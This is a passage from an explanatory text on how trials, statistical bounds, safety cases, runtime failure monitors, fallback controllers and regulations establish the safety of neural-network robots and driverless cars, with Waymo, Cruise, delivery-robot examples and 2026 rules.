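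- **Unreported crashes.** Waymo has to report minor crashes that human drivers often don't, so its analysts raise the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. This estimate is uncertain. However, dropping the adjustment altogether would turn an 80% reduction into 71%, which is still large.
- **New cars against old ones.** The human baseline includes worn-out cars and drunk drivers. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) answered part of this in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two injury claims where ordinary drivers would have had about 26, a reduction of 92%. Against drivers of recent models, the reduction was 90%. Two claims are a small number, and chance alone gives the 92% an interval of roughly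 72% to 99%.
- **Easier driving.** Waymo chooses its cities and can suspend service in bad weather. Matching the baseline by area and road type removes some of this advantage. Waymo's analysts also argue that its cars spend more time than average in dense districts, where people crash more often. Nobody has equally good data for matching weather.
- **Company data.** The authors work for Waymo, and the mileage is the company's own figure. Outsiders can check the crash reports and repeat the calculation, but they can't verify the miles.

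I find the evidence of fewer injury crashes convincing for the cities and period it covers, because none of these objections looks large enough to explain a reduction of 80% or more. The evidence doesn't extend to other companies' cars, or to dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. No child had been hit, so the problem could not have shown up in injury statistics.

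Waymo's former competitor Cruise shows how little a short record can establish. In September 2023, Cruise reported that its cars had compared favourably with human drivers over their first million driverless miles. The next month, one of its cars struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits. A million miles without such an event supports an upper limit of only three per million miles.

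### Trials that differ from use

Every bound in this section assumes that the trials resemble later use. Suppose 300 clean runs cover conditions that make up 95% of a robot's working life, and nobody has tested the rest. The failure probability could then be as high as

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 100\% \approx 6\%$$

A further 3,000 clean runs under the same conditions would lower this only to about 5.1%. Fifty runs in the untested conditions would lower it much more. Runs can also share a cause of failure, in which case they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. In Cowling's study, the scores of different networks trained with Diffusion Policy had three times the variance expected from independent runs, so an interval that accounts for this is about 1.7 times wider.

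Using a test set repeatedly also weakens its bound. If developers try 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 cases and keep the best, the limit on the gap grows from 1.4 to only 2.3 points, as long as they choose all the networks before seeing any results. The effect is much larger in small tests. If 20 controllers each succeed half the time, there is a 67% chance that at least one scores eight or more out of ten. Cowling chose one of his training methods because a pilot network scored 9 out of 10. A second network, trained the same way on the same demonstrations, scored 6 and then 8.

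Recht, Roelofs and colleagues compared the effects of reusing a test set and changing its data in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Researchers had been tuning image classifiers to the same public test set for years, so Recht and colleagues built a new one, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and the newest lost no more accuracy than the older ones, which suggests that repeated use was not the main cause. It is more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder. Moving to a new city or a new kitchen can change accuracy even more than this careful copy of the test did.

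Software changes during the count create a similar problem. Suppose a fleet makes 2,700 clean runs with older versions and 300 with the newest. Dividing 3 by 3,000 gives a limit of 0.1% on the average over all versions, but the limit for the newest version alone is 3 divided by 300, or 1%. Waymo's mileage also combines several software versions, so the reductions describe the fleet's history and apply to today's software only if the updates haven't made it worse.

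Restarting the count after each repair is safer, but it gives the controller repeated chances to pass. Suppose the controller fails in 1% of runs and the repairs don't help. Each attempt at 300 clean runs has a 5% chance of success, so after 20 attempts the chance that at least one has succeeded is 64%. A tester who reports only the final 300 runs would claim far more confidence than the full test history supports.

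## What evidence justifies release and continued use?

Before a machine goes into use, somebody has to combine the proofs and trial results and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They usually present this judgment as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It contains a main claim, the assumptions behind it, the evidence for each assumption, and the doubts that would defeat the claim if they were right.

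### A safety case for a delivery robot

A hypothetical robot carries parcels along pavements at 6 km/h, and a neural network sets its speed and steering. Its operator claims that the robot will cause at most two injuries per 100,000 hours in one mapped town, by day and without snow. The operator allows one of those injuries for ordinary running in tested conditions and one for everything else.

Trials alone could support the first half of this budget, 0.00001 injuries per hour, after 300,000 hours without an injury. A hundred robots running ten hours a day would take 300 days to reach that total. To argue for release sooner, the operator has to break the claim into smaller assumptions that take less time to test. The numbers here are illustrative.

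| Assumption | Test before release | Monitor in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The loaded robot can slow by 2 m/s² on wet paving | Braking trials on each surface with worn tyres | Compare commanded and measured braking |
| It locates people within 5 m to the nearest 0.3 m | Complete held-out runs, scored separately by light and weather | Compare the camera with a lidar |
| It stays on mapped pavements, by day, without snow | Attempts to send it elsewhere | Limits on position, light and temperature |
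| People rarely step out less than 1.5 m ahead | Counts from recordings of the same streets | Count of emergency stops |
| A remote operator answers within 30 seconds | Unannounced calls during ordinary shifts | Log of response times |
| The robot runs the tested model file | Check of the file's fingerprint | The same check at every start |

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would undermine a claim. Some defeaters are direct evidence against the claim, such as a recording of the robot running into somebody who stood in plain view. Others remove a reason to believe the claim without showing that it is false. For example, the held-out runs may come from streets that also supplied the training data, or the camera and lidar may sit behind the same muddy window, so that both miss the same pedestrian. If a reviewer notices that the recordings contain hardly any small children,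 the operator can run trials with child-sized dummies, or narrow the claim by keeping the robot away from schools when children arrive and leave. A doubt that nobody can resolve stays in the safety case as a known risk.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks claims into smaller claims until each can be supported by evidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes its use for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables with sonar. The main objective, following the pipe without hitting anything, branches into parts that engineers can examine separately, alongside concerns such as battery management. The diagram makes gaps easier to see, but it can't show whether an assumption about the sea is true. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's guidance *Verification of the learned model* notes that specifying and checking assumptions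 about the environment is difficult for every verification method.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and failing tasks

A runtime monitor watches the controller in use and can raise an alarm or hand over control. The simplest monitors check measurements against a written rule. In one of the workshop's case studies, a monitor checked the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse. In another, engineers deliberately introduced faults into the robot arm for catching space debris, and the arm's monitors detected them.

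No simple rule covers everything a camera might see, so other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs. A common method is to record the network's internal values for many training pictures and measure how far the values for a new picture lie from them. The developer then sets an alarm threshold, for example one that 99% of familiar pictures stay below. At ten pictures a second, the remaining 1% would produce 360 alarms an hour, so the developer has to raise the threshold or require several unfamiliar pictures in a row before an alarm. These monitors also detect unfamiliarity rather than danger, so a harmless change such as a newly painted shop front can set off an alarm, and a robot can drop a glass without setting one off if the kitchen looks just like the training pictures.

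Monitors for vision-language-action models therefore try to predict whether the current task will fail. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of success from the model's internal activations. It assigns a random list of +1s and −1s to each moment of the successful demonstrations and trains a small network to reproduce these lists. If a situation occurs only once, the network can learn its list exactly, and the average square of its outputs is 1. If a situation occurs 100 times, with a different list each time, the best prediction is the average of those lists, and the average square is about 0.01. A large average square therefore indicates a situation that was rare in the successful demonstrations.

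The score also depends on the stage of the task, because an open gripper is normal before the robot picks something up but a bad sign afterwards. A final step converts the score into a probability, using a fit to a small set of successful and failed runs. In simulation, handing doubtful runs to an expert raised the success rate compared with no help. Random handovers would also raise it if the expert were good enough, so a comparison with random handovers at the same rate is more useful. SAFE, a detector from 2025, trains on failed runs from the start, which provides more direct information but requires a varied collection of failures.

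In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tested whether OpenVLA's confidence could warn of failure. OpenVLA assigns probabilities to a list of options for each part of an action, and its confidence is the probability of the option it chooses. The usual measure of such a warning is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scores would give 0.5. OpenVLA's raw confidence scored 0.45, so it was useless as a warning. Training on pairs of successful and failed runs raised the score to 0.74.

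The training also changed the robot's behavior, and its average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A separate detector with only 4,097 parameters scored 0.64 and did not change the controller. With 100 test runs, the difference between 0.74 and 0.64 was not statistically clear, so the small detector may be the better choice.

Godwin set no alarm threshold, so the experiment gives no false-alarm or miss rates. An AUROC of 0.74 can correspond to many pairs of rates. If the scores of successful and failed runs both followed bell curves of the same width, the options would include these:

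| Failed runs missed | Successful runs interrupted |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 77% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 65% | 10% |

None of these would suit a robot working without supervision. The test set is also too small to show that any detector has a low miss rate. The original controller failed 42 of the 100 runs, and even if a detector had caught all 42, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be 6.9%. To show a miss rate of at most 1% with the same confidence, a developer would have to collect 299 failures, and the detector would have to catch every one.

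### A simple controller in reserve

An alarm is only useful if something safe can happen next. In the Simplex arrangement, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a simple verified controller stands by while a more capable one runs the machine. Let $R$ be a set of safe states in which the simple controller can keep the machine indefinitely. At every step, a checker applies the rule

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{the network's action} & \text{if every possible next state lies in } R \\ \text{the simple controller's action} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

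A machine that starts in $R$ therefore never leaves it. If the network's action could take the machine outside, the simple controller acts instead and keeps it in $R$. The proof requires a model of the machine but no assumptions about the network, which can be any size.

For the delivery robot, the simple controller brakes at 2 m/s². At 6 km/h, or 1.67 m/s, the robot needs 0.69 m to stop. Suppose the checker runs every 0.1 seconds and the network could accelerate the robot at 1 m/s² between checks. The robot might then cover 0.17 m, reach 1.77 m/s and need another 0.78 m to stop. The checker must therefore take over when an obstacle is 0.95 m away. If it took over only at 0.70 m, the robot could be about 0.25 m short of the space it needed. An error of 0.3 m in the measured distance raises the required takeover distance to 1.25 m.

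These distances assume that the obstacle is stationary and that the checker detects it. If the checker and the network share a camera, both will miss a pedestrian the camera misses, which is a good reason to give the checker its own lidar or bumper. Simplex works best where stopping is safe. Nobody has a simple verified controller that can finish folding a shirt or carrying a hot pan across a kitchen.

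### Outside the tested conditions

A monitor matters most when the machine leaves the conditions in which its other evidence holds. Suppose proofs and trials support 0.00001 injuries per hour for the delivery robot inside those conditions. Fog or roadworks take it outside them in 1% of hours, the monitor misses 5% of these cases, and each miss leads to an injury. The result is

$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0005 \text{ injuries per hour}$$

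or one every 2,000 hours. This is 50 times the rate inside the tested conditions, and it brings the total to about 0.00051. A tenfold improvement in the proved bound would lower the total only to about 0.00050.

The operator allowed 0.00001 for everything outside the tested conditions. To meet this, the robot could stay indoors when the forecast mentions fog, so that it leaves the tested conditions in only 0.1% of hours, and the monitor could improve until it misses only 1% of cases. (It is pessimistic to assume that every miss causes an injury. If only one in 50 did, the original figures would already meet the allowance, but the operator would need tests in fog to show it.)

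Both percentages are hard to measure. The alarm log omits any departures that the monitor missed, so an operator who relies on it will count too few departures and find a miss rate of zero. Someone has to review a random sample of hours in which no alarm sounded. Staged tests help, but a monitor that catches 299 of 299 staged departures may still miss a kind that nobody thought to stage.

The fallback has its own risk. Let $e$ be the share of hours outside the tested conditions, $r$ the injury rate inside them, $m$ the miss rate, $h$ the chance that a miss causes an injury, $a$ the number of false alarms per hour and $f$ the chance that a fallback causes an injury. Then

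$$\text{total} = (1-e)\,r + e\,m\,h + \bigl(e(1-m) + (1-e)\,a\bigr)\,f$$

Suppose the robot's fallback is to stop where it is, and one stop in 1,000 injures somebody, such as a cyclist who rides into the robot. The table compares injuries per hour under two settings of the same monitor.

| Setting | Missed departures | Fallback stops | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misses 5%, one false alarm in 20 hours | 0.0005 | 0.00006 | 0.00057 |
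| Misses 1%, one false alarm in 2 hours | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.00061 |

The more sensitive setting prevents four fifths of the missed departures but makes the robot slightly more dangerous overall.

### Fallbacks that cause harm

Stopping is dangerous on a level crossing, in a motorway lane or in front of a fire station. Whatever the reason for the stop, a car with nobody inside has no driver whom a paramedic can ask to move it. On 8 July 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a pattern of interference with emergency services. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the cases included cars that drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", which is also the term in ISO 21448 for a hazard without a malfunction.

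Pulling over can be worse than stopping. In 2023, a Cruise car's software misjudged the kind of collision it had been in, so the car tried to pull over and dragged a pedestrian. It should have made an emergency stop. China's new mandatory standard for automated cars, GB 44721:2026, addresses the opposite case, where stopping is worse than pulling over. If the user fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes during its emergency manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

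A fallback that is safe for one machine can also fail when many machines need it at once. Suppose 1,000 robots each call a remote operator once every 20 hours, and each call takes two minutes. That is 100 minutes of work an hour, which five operators can handle easily. If fog makes all 1,000 robots call at once, the same five operators need almost seven hours to clear the queue. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped in junctions. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that the sudden rise in requests caused delays.

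### What survives retraining

After retraining a network, developers have to repeat both the tests and the proofs about its outputs. Monitors that use the network's internal activations also need new thresholds, because the same image may produce different activations in the retrained network.

The braking trials, traffic counts, list of hazards and unit tests of the surrounding code remain valid after retraining because they didn't depend on the weights. A Simplex guarantee also holds, as long as the checker and the simple controller don't use anything from the retrained network. This is a strong practical reason to keep safety functions separate from the part that changes most often.

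Even a small update may make a controller less reliable. Godwin trained about 8.4 million parameters, or 0.12% of OpenVLA's total, aiming only to improve its confidence scores. Before the update, the controller succeeded in 58 of 100 runs. Repeating the update with three different random seeds produced controllers that succeeded in 58, 54 and 53 of 100 runs.

Old trials can provide partial support for a new network through the inequality

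$$P(\text{new fails}) \le P(\text{old fails}) + P(\text{new fails where old succeeds})$$

Suppose 3,000 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the old network's failure probability is at most 0.1%. The developer then runs both networks in 3,000 matched scenes and finds none where only the new one fails, which limits the probability of such a failure to 0.1%, also at 95% confidence. Adding the two limits gives 0.2% for the new network, at 90% confidence because either limit could be wrong. Testing the new network alone in 3,000 real runs without a failure would have given 0.1% at 95% confidence. The comparison saves effort only if the matched runs are easier to carry out, for example in a simulator that reproduces the relevant differences.

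Recordings are enough only if the new network produces exactly the same action for every frame of an old run, because the run would then have gone the same way. This can happen after a change in the code that loads the network, but almost never after retraining.

Comparing the networks on matched scenes also reveals new failures that don't show up in the overall failure rate. For example, if the old network fails in 30 of 1,000 scenes and the new one in 20, the new one may have fixed 22 old failures and introduced 12 others. If several of the new failures involve pedestrians, the developer shouldn't release the update.

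### Incidents as tests of the assumptions

The operator has to update the safety case as the fleet gains experience. If the claimed injury rate for the delivery robots is 0.00001 per hour inside the tested conditions, 50,000 hours in those conditions should produce half an injury on average. One injury in that time is unsurprising, since the claimed rate implies a 39% chance of at least one. Three or more injuries would have a probability of only 1.4% if the claimed rate were true, and the operator should then stop relying on that rate.

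Checking the smaller assumptions can reveal a mistake much sooner than waiting for three injuries, and without anyone being hurt. For example, if the robot is assumed to misjudge a person's distance by more than 0.3 m in at most one encounter per 1,000, but the true rate is one in 100, a few thousand encounters are enough to notice the difference. Measures like this are called safety performance indicators in UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

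After an incident, investigators need to find which assumption was wrong or missing from the safety case, and then every other claim that relied on it. If a robot hits someone because mud covered both sensors, fixing the problem means correcting every calculation that treated the two sensors as independent, as well as replacing the dirty sensor window.

Sometimes the right response is to narrow the operational design domain. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. The suspension kept cars out of motorway construction zones while engineers worked on the cause.

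Regulators use incident reports in a similar way. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes of cars from Avride, an automated driving company, after reviewing the company's reports and video. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that NHTSA grouped the crashes by the behaviour involved, such as changing lanes or responding to an object that partly blocks the lane. Grouping crashes this way can reveal a common weakness in crashes that seem unrelated when examined one at a time.

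### What the official rules require

| Rule | Status | Main demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EASA's AI proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Process |
| ED-324/ARP6983, aviation | Still a draft in 2025 | Process |
| ISO 21448, cars | Published in 2022 | Process, with a risk target that the maker chooses |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in cars | Published in 2024 | Process |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 | Safety case, with no pass mark |
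| UN Regulation No. 185 and its global counterpart | Adopted in June 2026 | Safety case, management system and tests |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, automated cars | In force since 2022 | Process and tests, with an indicative number |
| US federal vehicle standards | In force, with driving tests planned | Tests of equipment, none yet of automated driving |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people and systems that work with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). An aircraft that flew without human oversight would need further rules. In an earlier concept paper, EASA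 asks applicants for quantified generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between measured and true error, but applicants have to work out the numbers themselves. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American project, is meant to provide a development process for learned components, much as DO-178C does for ordinary code.

The three industry standards for road vehicles and autonomous products also let developers set their own numerical limits. ISO 21448 requires developers to search for triggering conditions, set a criterion for acceptable risk and show that they meet it. ISO/PAS 8800 adds steps for data, training and the safety argument of an AI component. UL 4600 lists what a safety case must address, including faults in the argument itself, but doesn't prescribe a particular test or failure rate.

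The UN's vehicle forum adopted rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States. The rules require makers to show that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. They rely more on the maker's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

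The rules still require virtual, track and road tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a late amendment that requires makers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits. Draft guidance also proposes thresholds for reporting critical events after release. The delivery robot would not benefit from any of this yet, because the UN's expert groups concluded that delivery robots may need their own vehicle category.

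The EU's 2022 regulation, available on EUR-Lex, has a similar structure, but it also suggests an indicative criterion of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. Makers can use other measures if they can justify them. Trials alone would need 30 million hours without a death to support the $10^{-7}$ limit, so before release a maker could only argue that its system meets the limit, not demonstrate it.

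In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal agency approves an automated driving system before it goes on the road. The many numerical tests in the existing standards concern equipment. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will drive. As Covington points out, these cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but NHTSA treats whether they brake at the right moment as a separate question. A car could therefore pass the brake test even if its driving system never braked for pedestrians.

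NHTSA now plans a rulemaking to fill this gap. The rulemaking's entry, published by OMB, the White House budget office, describes objective, practicable and repeatable tests of driving skills, and measures to predict and track safety outcomes. A three-year, $5 million consortium will gather data for the first performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). The United States voted for the UN's global regulation, but the regulation has no legal force in the country unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking.

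### Argument or measured performance

NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that he wants standards under which a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". A safety case can't offer this certainty, because an assessor has to judge whether the argument is good enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stresses that the UN rules set no single performance threshold. The American and UN approaches differ partly because American law requires vehicle safety standards to be stated in objective terms, and it is hard to define objectively when a safety argument is convincing.

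Fixed tests are the same for every company, and persuasive writing can't change the results. But developers can train for a published test, and robot models that succeeded in over 90% of standard tasks have failed almost completely when the objects' positions changed. Fixed tests also cover little of the risk. Fifty runs of one driving skill without a failure support an upper limit of about 6% on its failure rate, which is far too high for a car that may need the skill every day. Varying the scenes and keeping some of them secret would make the tests harder to train for, but there would still be too few tests to measure rare failures.

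Safety cases can address rare failures, but they can also be done badly. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire risks. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A company that wants to sell a robot also has a reason to look for evidence that it is safe and neglect evidence that it isn't.

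The disagreement is therefore about whether authorities should worry more about gaps in the tests or weak judgement by assessors. For neural-network controllers, gaps in the tests look like the greater danger before release, because failures can depend on combinations of conditions that no published test contains. But an assessor should accept an argument only if each important assumption has a number that observations could contradict, such as the 0.1% of hours outside tested conditions. The crash record doesn't exist before release, but it can later justify keeping a fleet on the road, once there are enough miles to compare common kinds of crash with human driving.

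Staged release reduces how much people have to take on trust. In July 2026, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy robotaxis without manual controls, up to 2,500 a year for two years, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The exemption lets NHTSA issue operating authorisations that expand as the technology matures, so it can respond to evidence from the first cars before Zoox deploys thousands.

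The number of hours a fleet has run without a failure suggests how fast it should grow. After $H$ such hours, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is $3/H$ per hour. At that rate, the expected number of failures in the next stage is three if it also lasts $H$ hours, however large $H$ is, and 30 if it lasts ten times as long. Three injuries may still be too many, so in the early stages the delivery robot's operator could send an attendant with each robot or limit the robots to a slow walking pace.
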